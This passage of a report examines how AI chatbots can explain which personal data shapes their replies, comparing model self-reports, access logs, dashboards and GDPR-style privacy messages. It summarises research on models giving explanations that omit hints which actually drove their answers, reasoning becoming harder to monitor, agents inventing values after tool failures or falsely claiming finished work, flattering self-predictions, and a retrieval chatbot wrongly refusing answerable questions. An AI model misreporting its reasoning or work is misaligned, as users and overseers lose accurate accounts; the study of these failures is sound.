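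### Explanations that leave out the real influence

Researchers have studied invented causes for longer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the models followed this pattern when they answered new questions, but their written explanations left it out and gave other reasons for the choice.

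Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt and checked whether the models mentioned them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

A planted hint resembles personal data in a system prompt because both are information that someone other than the user adds to the context and that changes the answer. If the example assistant recommends a café in the user's city and then explains only that the café is popular, it has left out the city, just as the tested models left out the hint. The model had full access to the information, so better access would not have prevented the error.

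Newer models have improved, at least on some measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason in steps, meaning that their stated reasoning better matched what produced their answers. That comparison used only one kind of hint, a suggestion about the answer that a model might follow to please the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covers standard test questions without planted hints. The reasoning models did better there too, but they still sometimes gave reasons that could not be the real ones, such as when they defended contradictory answers to related questions.

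The improvement may not last. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more reasoning without writing it out, explanations based on the written steps will probably omit more.

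### How much models can detect about themselves

There is evidence that models have some self-knowledge, which training could strengthen. This matters more for "why" questions than for questions about stored data, because even perfect knowledge of its own internal activity would not give a model the contents of the payment record.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it drew on information that the records did not contain. Results from other tasks are less favourable. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

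*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled success from 2025, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. One feature of a product might count heavily, for example, and another very little. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The answers correlated with the real weights at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Models without the training could not guess the weights. The trained models may have recalled a learned fact about their preferences without observing their own decisions, but this makes little difference to a user who wants a true answer.

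The most direct experiments alter a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary text, which left a pattern that represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations in another conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

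When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. Lindsey considers this limited but real introspection, and says failures "remain the norm". The more capable of the tested models generally did best, so newer ones may do better. Even when a model succeeded, Lindsey could verify only that it had detected and named the concept. The model may have made up the rest of its description.

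In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its internal activity, which is the evidence of introspection Lindsey was looking for. But the second answer was wrong, because the researchers had chosen the word.

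*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the models in Lindsey's study raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and that they still detected an injected pattern when researchers removed it before asking the question. But critics have argued that a model may only be detecting that something is unusual, because it cannot reliably tell a change in its internal activity from a change in its input text. This objection matters for data access because users want to know where a piece of information came from.

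Self-knowledge seems to add very little when models answer ordinary questions about their behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often they dropped a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour from a description of the situation. The predictions had almost no correlation with the behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor, at 0.53.

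The tested models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The larger ones were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying what was particular to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also found a flattering bias, with models giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The researchers did not ask about data access, but a similar bias could produce false denials if a model treats reading someone's private information as bad behaviour.

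Training a model on its own record improved only some of its predictions. It also changed the model's behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it behaved before the training. A company that trained its assistant to describe its data access would have a related problem, because the description would be outdated as soon as the company added a tool.

### What a model can report correctly

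There is most reason to trust an assistant's self-report when the correct answer is already in its context, because copying text is among the things language models do best. Lindsey found that models could still transcribe a sentence while a researcher injected an unrelated concept into their activations at the same point. If the example assistant's 14 memory entries are in its context, it should usually be able to reproduce them unless an instruction prevents it.

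Assistants are much more likely to report a failed data lookup honestly when the failure is clearly labelled. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers agents whose tools failed to return a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value or invented a reason for its absence in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response stated that the tool had failed. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state reduced dishonest replies roughly tenfold.

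Guo and colleagues found that changing the prompts brought only limited improvement. The two results may be compatible. Many of the obstacles in their tests, such as mismatched sources, required the agent to work out that something was wrong, and telling an agent to be honest helps little if it has not noticed the problem. If the example assistant's calendar access has expired but a search returns an empty list instead of "access expired", the assistant may reply "You have no appointments this week".

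In the file-review experiment, by contrast, agents made false claims even though the record of their work was in their own context. This is likely because the record did not list the unread files, so an agent would have had to compare the full set of files with those it had opened. Chatbots have the same difficulty with questions about completeness. A chatbot can list its memory entries by copying them, but to answer "Is that everything you have on me?" it needs information about records outside its context.

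A company might also try to check a model's explanations by examining its internal activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description must have captured much of the information in them. In principle, such a tool could show whether the user's city was represented in the activations when the assistant chose a café, even if the assistant gave a different reason.

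In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A business that rents a model from another company usually cannot do this monitoring because it does not have access to the activations.

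## Choosing between chat answers, access logs and dashboards

Any company that runs a chatbot can log the data its software passes to the model and answer privacy questions from that log, even if it rents the model from another company and cannot inspect the activations. The model still has to interpret the user's question, but the facts come from a source that someone can check.

### Three ways to produce an answer

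A self-report, in which the model answers unaided, takes no extra work to build and can handle questions nobody planned for. It is a reasonable way to answer questions that only require copying from the conversation, such as "What did I tell you about my trip earlier in this chat?" For most other privacy questions, the company has to check its records to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so relying on self-reports does not save it that extra work for long.

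A company can instead have its software search the published privacy notice and help pages, then either show the matching passage unchanged or give it to the model to answer from. This can supply the purposes, recipients and storage periods that apply to users in general, but it cannot show whether the assistant read a particular user's calendar this morning. It costs fairly little because the company has to publish the notice anyway, though someone must keep every page up to date.

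A chatbot can retrieve an accurate passage that doesn't apply to the person asking. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers published with it give several storage periods for chats with Gemini. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, and keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years. Each period correctly answers "How long do you keep my chats?" for some chats, so the chatbot needs the user's settings to choose between them.

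Published pages can also fail to match the product or contradict each other. In June, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that Gemini's voice mode could use memories of past chats, under the same permissions as text chat. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes asking about past chats as unavailable in voice mode "for now". The two pages may concern slightly different features, but a retrieval system that found only Google's help page would probably tell a voice user that Gemini Live doesn't use earlier chats.

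For a record-based answer, ordinary code looks up the user's settings, stored data and logs, and puts the results into sentences a person wrote in advance. The answer can also cover billing and safety records if the company connects those systems. Record-based answers fail when a log has gaps, a query skips one of the data stores, or the prepared wording misdescribes the data. These faults usually affect every user in the same way, but a model's mistake may appear in one conversation and not in the next. A tester can therefore find a fault in a record-based answer, and an engineer can fix it once.

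Record-based answers also take the most work to build. The company has to connect each store, check who is asking, protect the logs and change the code whenever it gives the assistant a new tool. Some questions need both the records and the notice. If the example user asks "How do you know my city, and how long do you keep it?", the assistant gets the city and its origin from the records and the storage period from the notice.

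### An access log at work

Suppose the example user asks where to have dinner, and the assistant recommends a café. While preparing the reply, the software writes four lines to its access log.

| Time | Source | Fields read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:42:07 | Saved memory | Text of 14 entries, 2 of them tagged as health | Personalise replies |
| 18:42:07 | Location estimate | City | Give local results |
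| 18:42:11 | Calendar | Times and titles of today's 3 events | Answer the user's request |
| 18:42:12 | Chat history | 2 passages from 1 earlier chat | Answer the user's request |

The user then asks, "What did you look at to suggest that?" The software finds the lines for that reply and composes an answer from them:

> For this suggestion, the assistant received all 14 of your saved memories, including 2 about health, and your city, which we estimate from your internet address. It also read the times and titles of 3 events in today's calendar and 2 passages from an earlier chat. This record does not show how much each item affected the suggestion. You can open the record in your privacy settings.

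Without the log, the model might have replied:

> I checked your calendar to see when you were free and picked a popular café nearby. I can't see your other conversations.

The unaided reply is right about the calendar. It leaves out all 14 memories, does not indicate how the assistant determined what was "nearby", and falsely denies access to the earlier chat. It is also shorter and more natural than the record-based reply, so the user would have little reason to doubt it.

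The purpose column is easy to get wrong. In the example, it holds fixed labels that a person assigned to each kind of access. If the model instead filled in the column when requesting a search, the company would later be presenting the model's self-report as a record. If model-generated reasons are useful for debugging, they can go in a separate field labeled as such.

The software should write each log line when it fetches the data, before it passes anything to the model. If it waits until the reply is finished and crashes before then, the access goes unrecorded. It should also log failed attempts and mark them as failures, so that they do not look like empty results. When the assistant delegates work to another agent, the software should log that agent's reads on separate lines linked to the same reply. Reads by background processes, such as one that goes through old chats to update a memory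 summary, also need separate lines.

Even with good logging, a large system may produce more log lines than anyone can check. The ICO finds it unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may come to rely on supervisor agents. These would help spot misuse, but their summaries of the log would also be AI-generated, so answers to users should come from the log lines themselves.

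Logs need to record changes to stored data as well as reads. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans, which can show what an entry used to contain. On Claude's business plans, the system logs when an organisation's owner turns memory on or off, but not when individual members edit their memories, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. That log therefore cannot show when an entry changed.

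An access log is personal data. A line showing that the assistant read two health entries reveals that the user has health entries, even if it quotes none of their text. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a customer could learn when and why the bank had consulted his data, but not normally the names of the employees involved. A company that starts logging to improve its answers should expect people to request the log too.

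The company also has to decide how much to log and for how long. If the log copies the text of each memory, it keeps that text after the user deletes the memory. Storing only counts and categories, as in the example, avoids this, but the log then cannot show in December exactly what the assistant read in June. Counts and categories are usually enough to answer the user, and they do less harm if the log leaks. When the log lines for a reply have expired, the assistant should say that the record no longer exists and should not try to reconstruct it.

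### The displays beside the chat

Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, a controller should, where possible, be able to give people remote access to a secure system where they can see their own data directly. Because this is only a recital, a company does not break the law just by lacking a dashboard. A dashboard that covers only memory and chats does not fully satisfy an access request.

By late 2026 the five best-known consumer assistants all let users view saved memory, but in different forms. Anthropic presents Claude's memory as short files, one per topic. Microsoft and Meta list separate details. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT show a summary, although some ChatGPT users can switch back to the older list. A summary is easier to read than a long list, but a user who wants to remove one fact cannot be sure that the summary includes it. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary may omit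 details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources that it does not display individually.

| Assistant | Memory display | Related features in the chat | Other information that replies can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Summary, or a list of saved memories | "Sources" may appear below a reply | Details missing from the summary, and connected apps |
| Gemini | Summary | A "Previous chats" label may appear below a reply | Connected apps and general location |
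| Claude | Files arranged by topic | Searches of old chats appear as they happen, with links to the chats | Past chats, on paid plans |
| Copilot | List of saved memories | A "Memory updated" notice appears in Copilot Chat | Activity in Bing, Edge and MSN, if the user allows it |
| Meta AI | List of saved details | Users can type "Forget that I'm a vegan" | Profile details, location, and interests based on activity |

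The last column matters because users may mistake the memory page for a full list of what shapes their replies. Meta AI is the clearest case. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* describes a policy that lets replies draw on activity other businesses report to Meta. The policy is due to start in July 2026 in the US and several other countries. The same change removed a control that let users disconnect this activity from their accounts. Meta also shares memory between accounts that a person has joined in one Accounts Center.

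A permission list shows which outside sources an assistant may read. Google lets eligible US subscribers connect Workspace, Photos, Search services and YouTube to Gemini separately, and switch personalisation off for a single chat. Meta puts calendars under "App connections", according to its help page for its AI glasses. A user who sees that their calendar is connected still does not know whether the assistant read it today. One permission can also cover more than one use. OpenAI says that when memory is on, information ChatGPT reads from a connected Google account may help to personalise ChatGPT, subject to the user's settings.

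Activity pages show what the user and the assistant did. Gemini's page includes saved chats and lets users delete them, but it has documented gaps. When users turn off the setting that saves activity, Google still keeps their chats for up to 72 hours without showing them on the page. According to its privacy information, Google also temporarily logs web page content to users' accounts when they use Gemini in Chrome, and this content does not appear on the activity page either.

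Download tools give users a copy of their data to keep. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes an export as a CSV file, which opens in a spreadsheet. Claude's exports include memory. Meta warns that its download link may take up to 30 days to arrive, and users then have four days to fetch the file. A download is therefore a poor way to find out why an assistant has just mentioned a user's sister, but it lets users search and compare their data without relying on the company's screens.

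Source labels appear directly under the reply, where users may question it. ChatGPT's "Sources" can point to a past chat, a memory, a file or an e-mail. OpenAI warns that they may not show every factor, and Google warns that Gemini may display its "Previous chats" label incorrectly. Claude shows a search of past chats as a tool call, which is visible in the conversation. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed this because users can see when and how Claude consults earlier conversations. He identified Claude's two tools for searching past chats by asking Claude to list them.

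A display of tool calls can still miss data that the software loads without a search. In the dinner example, it would show the calendar and the chat history but not the 14 memories or the city. A label built from the access log would show all four.

A permission prompt lets the user approve or refuse an action before it happens. The ICO notes that an organisation can configure an agent to request permission before accessing certain personal information. For the example assistant, a prompt before the first calendar search would be sensible, but with a prompt before every search, people would probably start pressing "Allow" without reading. In a useful variant from Anthropic, users who have opted in to sensitive memories see a notice each time Claude saves one. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, so Claude does not save sensitive topics in those versions. Because saving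 depends on the notice, a display fault cannot lead to a change the user isn't told about.

### Evidence on whether people use dashboards

*Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of a large company's dashboard, predates chatbots with memory. It surveyed 153 people in the US about My Activity, the page where Google lists searches, videos watched and map use. Only 36% had ever visited the page, although it had existed for almost five years and every respondent had held a Google account for more than three.

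Farke and colleagues then had the participants explore their own page for two minutes. Afterwards, 76% thought it helped them understand what Google collects, and a third had reacted with surprise. Yet concern about Google's data collection fell for 40% of participants and rose for 15%, and 25% planned to use Google's products differently.

These results may mean that people looked, understood and were content. Farke and colleagues more cautiously suggested that many users may be resigned to data collection or find it too much work to manage. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right, because it had no control group and recorded intentions, not later behaviour. The figures do show that a dashboard can reassure users without leading them to change anything, so for a company that has to inform people, falling concern is a poor measure of whether they understood.

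The study also gives a reason to keep a dashboard even if the chat answers are excellent. When Farke and colleagues showed participants items from their own history, 92% remembered recent searches, but only 53% remembered searches from 18 months earlier. A list can remind people of things they have forgotten and so would not ask a chatbot about. However, a fifth of participants suspected that My Activity did not show everything. The gaps in Gemini's activity page suggest that this suspicion is reasonable and that a dashboard should list what it leaves out.

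*Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* (2022) looked at the same Google page as a way to manage recordings and other data from Google's voice assistant. Participants knew little about what the assistant collected and were uncomfortable sharing 17.7% of the items with Google. The dashboard was useful but did not help long-time users manage their privacy effectively. Showing people even one sensitive item significantly changed how usable they found the page.

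That finding suggests an easy improvement to the example user's memory page, which could put the two health entries at the top instead of listing all 14 by date. A classifier built for the voice-assistant study to find sensitive items scored 95% on a measure that combines the share of sensitive items it caught with the share of its flags that were right. It will still miss some, and people disagree about what is sensitive, so the page needs the full list underneath.

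Few researchers have tested privacy controls inside a chat. *Saving the Day for Users in Web Platforms* (Vanezi, Kallenou and Papadopoulos, 2023) presents a prototype for an online shop. Users press buttons instead of typing and follow fixed paths, such as "Access personal data" and then "Can I have a copy?" The chatbot reads the shop's database and returns a PDF of the person's data. For policy questions, such as how long the shop keeps data, it uses answers the shop's administrator typed into a form. The design is record-based and uses no language model, but a wrong policy answer from the administrator would reach every user.

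Only 27 people took part in the evaluation, and they watched a demonstration video and filled in a questionnaire without having to find their own data with the tool. They rated it "excellent" for attractiveness, and about nine in ten said it would help them trust websites more with their data. The study did not check whether the tool's answers deserved that trust. Vanezi and colleagues chose buttons so that users would not need to know what to ask. They thought a more intelligent chatbot would need careful research first, because people might miss privacy options by wording a request badly.

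### One set of records for chat and dashboard

A dashboard suits people who want to inspect their data, compare it and come back to it later. It shows the same data on each visit unless something has changed, and users can check it against a download. But they have to find it first, and reaching one Copilot history page means opening "Privacy", then "Empower your productivity", then "Copilot". Someone who struggles with menus and forms, or who is talking to a voice assistant while cooking, will often find it much easier to ask. As voice modes gain access to memory and connected apps, more people will use personal data by voice, without a page in view.

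The chat can serve these people without generated facts. In Meta's AI chats with businesses, a user can type one command to delete the current conversation for the user, Meta and the business, and another to get a download link. Ordinary code runs both commands. The weakness is that people have to know them. A language model can help by recognising "get rid of this chat" as a request for deletion and calling the same function.

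A combined design uses one records service with a small set of queries, such as "list this user's memories", "list connected accounts" and "show what the assistant read for this reply". The dashboard displays the results as pages. When a user asks about their data in the chat, the model picks the query, and the software inserts the names, counts and dates into the reply. For general questions, the software inserts a passage from the notice. Each reply links to the matching dashboard page so that users can check it.

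When a chatbot looks up a user's records, the software must take the user's identity from the signed-in session and never from the model, or a cleverly worded message might fetch someone else's records. Each query should also return a status so that the reply can mention when a source, such as the calendar log, is unavailable. Otherwise, the user could mistake the remaining entries for the whole record. In voice mode, the assistant can read out the number of saved memories and send the health entries to the user's phone.

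Requests to forget something need the same care, because the information may be stored in several places. To remove a fact that Gemini took from a connected app, a user has to delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but does not delete its source. The reply "Done, I've forgotten that" could mislead users of either product. A reply based on the system's records can be specific: "I deleted the memory about your back pain. The chat where you mentioned it is still in your history. Do you want to delete that too?"

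Drawing on the same records keeps the chat and the dashboard consistent, but any mistake in the records will appear in both. If the memory store wrongly lists the user as diabetic, both will show the error, and their agreement may make it more convincing. Both should therefore offer a way to correct the entry. In Gemini, a menu below each reply already lets users submit a legal request, which in the EU can include asking Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses.

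A small company can start with a plain page that lists memories and connected accounts, plus a log line for each time the system reads data. Together these cover many of the questions that models answer badly, and the chat can link to the page until the company has built the queries. If a supplier hosts the memory or runs the searches, the company will also need the supplier's log lines, and it should secure access to them in the contract before launch.

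## Giving privacy information in the conversation

Records and dashboards help people who ask what a company does with their data, but the company must also inform people who never ask. In a chat, it can do this with short scripted messages at sign-up, before the assistant reads a new source, and whenever the company's practices change. The model can answer questions in between, provided its answers stay close to the privacy notice.

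In 2016, before ChatGPT, Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues proposed in *PriBots* that chatbots could explain data practices and let people make privacy choices in the same dialogue. Brüggemeier and Lalone (2022), in *Perceptions and reactions to conversational privacy initiated by a conversational user interface*, simulated such conversations with speaking chatbots on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that talking about privacy could make the chatbot feel more private and secure, and participants' choices suggested that they wanted to hear the information in dialogue. But a soothing message could have the same effect while telling people very little.

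### Before the first message

The example assistant's first scripted message belongs on the sign-up screen, and the software should not estimate the user's city until the user has moved past that screen. The message could read:

> Example Company runs this assistant and is responsible for your data. We use your messages to answer you. We also save facts from your chats to personalise later replies, and we estimate your city from your internet address to give local results. We keep your chats until you delete them, and we keep safety-review records after that. You can get a copy of your data, correct it or delete it in Privacy settings. You can also read the full privacy notice.

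The right to object needs a separate message. This one assumes that the company relies on its own legitimate interests to estimate the city:

> You have the right to object to our use of your location. Tap here to object.

The third message is a question. Storing health facts for personalisation will normally require explicit consent, so the company can't bury it in the first message:

> Do you want the assistant to save facts about your health when you mention them, or not save them? You can change this later.

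The "Save" and "Don't save" buttons are the same size. Their wording also matters. *Privacy Strategies for Conversational AI and their Influence on Users' Perceptions* (Leschanowsky, Popp and Peters, 2023) found this with text chatbots that asked for people's credit card information or location. After the task, each participant got one of four versions of a question about keeping the data. The baseline was "I will save your data for future interactions now, okay?", worded to nudge people into agreeing, as manipulative cookie banners do. The second version asked the same question but made people wait 20 seconds before their answer went through. The third made people type "save" or "delete", and the fourth asked only whether to delete the data.

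The strategies significantly changed what people decided, but not how private they thought the chatbot was, although Brüggemeier and Lalone had found an effect on perceived privacy. The results may differ because all four of these versions gave people some choice. Another possible reason is that Leschanowsky and colleagues wanted participants to believe the chatbot could read their real data, whereas the earlier banking task used an invented card number. A company can't judge from its users' comfort whether its wording has steered them. The save-or-delete version is the best model for the health question because it names both options.

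### Before the assistant reads a new source

A privacy notice shown at sign-up loses its effect as people's use of the assistant changes. Someone who accepted it to get help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to remember it a year later when describing a divorce. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the US who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or planning and gradually began confiding in the chatbot, often without noticing the change. They expected more privacy than the law gave them.

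In lab studies, *Speaking in Private* (Melzner, Bonezzi and Meyvis, 2023) found that people still expect privacy after opting in to share information, especially when they speak instead of typing. A voice assistant may therefore have more reason than a text chatbot to repeat the main privacy points when it is about to use new information.

For the example assistant, the clearest such moment is the first calendar search. When the model requests the search, the software pauses the request and shows a prompt. The sentences are fixed, but the software fills in the dates and the kinds of detail from the request itself, so the prompt matches what it is about to fetch:

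> To answer this, the assistant needs to search your calendar for today. It will read the times and titles of your events, which can include other people's names. What it reads stays in this chat until you delete the chat, even if you disconnect the calendar in Privacy settings. We don't use it to train our models.

The user can choose "Search once", "Search whenever I ask" or "Don't search". If the user refuses, the assistant answers without the calendar and says so.

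The last sentence of the prompt is harder to keep true than it looks, because the transcript includes the copied calendar entries. A company that trains on transcripts would also train on those entries unless its software tags them and removes them first, along with any passages in which the assistant repeats them.

The table compares the scripted messages with the information that Article 13 requires.

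| Article 13 item | Sign-up messages | Calendar prompt | Left to the full notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's identity and contact details | Name | No | Address and other contact details |
| Data protection officer | No | No | Contact details, if there is an officer |
| Purposes | Answers, personalisation, local results | Answering this request | Billing, security and all other purposes |
| Legal basis | No | No | The basis for each purpose, and any legitimate interest |
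| Recipients | No | No | Hosting firms, payment firms and others |
| Transfers outside the EU | No | No | Countries and safeguards |
| Storage periods | Chats only | Calendar text in the chat | All other records, including the safety-review log |
| Rights over the data | Copy, correction, deletion, objection | No | Restriction of use, and moving data to another service |
| Withdrawing consent | For health memories | By disconnecting | Any other consent |
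| Complaint to a regulator | No | No | The right to complain |
| Whether the person must provide the data | No | No | Which details are compulsory, and why |
| Automated decisions | No | No | Whether there are any, their logic and consequences |

Seven of the twelve items appear in neither place. Adding them would make people scroll past a message they might otherwise read, so the link to the full notice has to work both before and after sign-up.

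Users may also ask the assistant for advice before they press a button. In *Assessing Privacy Policies with AI*, Aydin, Diebel-Fischer and colleagues (2024) asked whether consent meets the GDPR's standard if a person relied only on a language model's account of a privacy policy. They were discussing independent tools, but the doubt is greater when the model belongs to the company that wants the consent. If the example user asks "Is it safe to connect my calendar?", gets a wrong answer and then agrees, the company would have trouble showing that the consent was informed. The fixed text should therefore stay next to the buttons, whatever the model has just written.

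### Answering follow-up questions

PriBot, an early privacy policy chatbot, answered questions by quoting the passage it ranked as most relevant. People could trust the words because they came from the policy itself, but might not understand them. A language model can explain the passage more simply, but the explanation can be wrong.

The most useful evidence on such errors comes from a test of PRISMe, a browser extension that explains the privacy policy of the website a person is visiting. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann first reported the test in a short paper, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025). Their full paper, *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2026), covers the same participants and replies, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds examples and a second experiment.

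PRISMe gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full text of a privacy policy, showed a smiley and a dashboard with ratings, and let people ask questions in a chat. The 22 participants, from two German cities, ranged from novices to a data protection officer, and all of them rarely or never read privacy policies. They looked at a news site and PayPal, compared four online bookshops, and then explored sites they chose themselves. They asked 368 questions in total.

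Freiberger and colleagues found faults in 60 of the 368 replies, or 16.3%.

| Fault | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering language from the policy | 12 | TikTok shares data with "trusted partners to operate and improve the app" |
| Relevant information left out | 12 | The answer is "under the relevant sections" of the policy |
| Too general | 8 | Users can withdraw consent by "changing certain settings" |
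| Invented details | 5 | PayPal has external audits of its data anonymisation, which its policy did not mention |
| Misunderstood question | 4 | A summary, when the person had asked for the full list |
| Mixed signals | 2 | PayPal collects many kinds of data, but only what is necessary |
| Incomplete copy of the policy | 13 | No clear details about security measures |
| Lost links or page layout | 4 | No link to the request form |

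The 17 faults in the last two rows came from the way the extension copied websites. A company's own chatbot can avoid them because the company has the original text of its notice. The other 43 faults were in about 12% of the replies. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

A company's chatbot might do worse than PRISMe in other ways. Freiberger and colleagues instructed PRISMe's model to assess each policy as a data-protection expert on an ethics council, but its chat replies still picked up the companies' reassuring tone. A company normally instructs its assistant to be friendly and represent the brand, which could make the model more likely to adopt that tone. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

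The count of five invented details is also lenient for this purpose, because Freiberger and colleagues accepted general background knowledge when a policy lacked the answer, as long as it was correct and did not contradict the policy. An independent tool can reasonably explain what companies usually do, but if a company's own assistant says "chats are usually deleted after 30 days", the user will take it as a promise about that company's chats.

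Participants rated PRISMe 88.9 out of 100 for usability and reported that they understood the policies better, but the study did not test their understanding. Some doubted whether an answer came from the policy, and six suggested adding links to the relevant sections.

For the second experiment, Freiberger and colleagues changed the chat so that it first retrieved up to four relevant passages and answered from those. If it found too little, it had to decline to answer. It could add general advice only if it labelled it as such. They then reran 339 of the questions, leaving out those that depended on earlier messages.

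The new version gave 196 answers, of which 185 were correct and fully faithful to the policy. None contained invented details or flattering language. Five still left out relevant information because the search had not found every right or outside company the policy listed. Since this method can miss items in a list, a company's chatbot should show the full list of rights or recipients exactly as it appears in the notice.

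The drawback was 143 refusals to answer. Freiberger and colleagues judged 45 of them right, because the policy did not contain the answer, and another 42 acceptable, because the policy was vague or only implied an answer. Incomplete copies of policies caused 13 more. In the remaining 43 cases, the search missed the relevant passage or the question required reading the whole policy. In one case, the chatbot declined to answer a question about security even though the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls.

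The wording of a refusal therefore matters. PRISMe told people that the policy did not provide enough context for a reliable answer, which was false when the search had simply missed it. The example assistant should claim less and offer another route:

> I couldn't find this in our privacy notice. You can search the full notice here, or I can send your question to our privacy team.

The company can also count the questions its assistant declines to answer. If many users ask which firms are "trusted partners", the company should name them in the notice. An independent tool has to work with the published notice, because only the company can correct it.

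Many companies have a lot to correct. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents that six US chatbot developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in force in May 2025. The researchers mainly used California's privacy law as their standard, and some of the documents have changed since, but European guidance describes similar problems. Companies often wrote that they "may" use some kind of data, and the researchers could not always tell whether they did.

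They checked whether each company trained its models on eight sources of data, such as chats, uploaded images and user feedback. In 22 of the 48 cases they recorded "Not Specified", meaning that the documents didn't address the question or were ambiguous. They also seem to have made a mistake, because their text includes Google among the companies that may train on uploaded images, while their table has "No" for Google. If specialists with months to work can be inconsistent about what a policy says, a model that answers in two seconds will not reliably interpret it correctly.

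A chatbot that answers faithfully can't be more specific than its source. Meta, for example, stated in its privacy policy that it keeps information "as long as we need it" for its products, legal duties and other interests. A chatbot with only that sentence could repeat it, decline to answer or invent a specific period. Better retrieval would not help, because the source doesn't give one.

Retrieval can also fail when the facts are in a document the assistant doesn't search. King and colleagues found that companies often put important details about AI in help pages and separate notices. OpenAI described its practices across at least six documents. Amazon's main privacy policy did not mention AI training, although Amazon told users in a notice in its Nova chatbot that it might keep their interactions to improve its AI models. An assistant that searched only the main policy would have found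 nothing about training.

Before building a chatbot that explains its privacy notice, a company should put every fact about its data use into the notice and replace each "may" with a condition, such as "if you turn on memory". It can then ask two people who have read the notice the same questions, and if their answers differ, neither the notice nor the chatbot is ready.

### Announcing a change

Suppose the example company decides to train its models on users' chats, which it has not done before. Before it starts, it should show this message in the chat and send the same text by e-mail:

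> From 1 March 2027, we want to use your new chats to train our models. We won't use your health memories or anything the assistant reads in your calendar. If you do nothing, we won't use your chats. You can allow training now and change your mind later. The privacy notice explains what will change.

Here the company trains only on the chats of people who agree. Many companies instead train on chats unless users opt out. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would do this with consumer chats, and after that change all six developers in King and colleagues' study used chats for training by default. A company with that default needs a more prominent message, because users who miss the message will have their chats used for training.

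King and colleagues also found that most of the companies e-mailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the separate notices and help pages. If an assistant answers from those pages, the company needs to treat them as part of its privacy notice and announce changes to them too.

When a new version of the privacy notice takes effect, the assistant's answers must change the same day. The company can give each version a start date and have the software retrieve only the version in force. Old answers remain in users' chat histories, and the model may copy one when a user returns to an old conversation. To prevent this, the software should look up the notice again for every privacy question and show the version's date below the answer.

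### People the chat cannot reach

None of these messages reaches the colleague whose hospital appointment is in the user's calendar, or the people whose e-mails an assistant reads.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed this problem on 4 December 2026. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it said it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies that it supervises for the EU, and had raised "a number of critical data protection concerns" with them. It did not name the companies.

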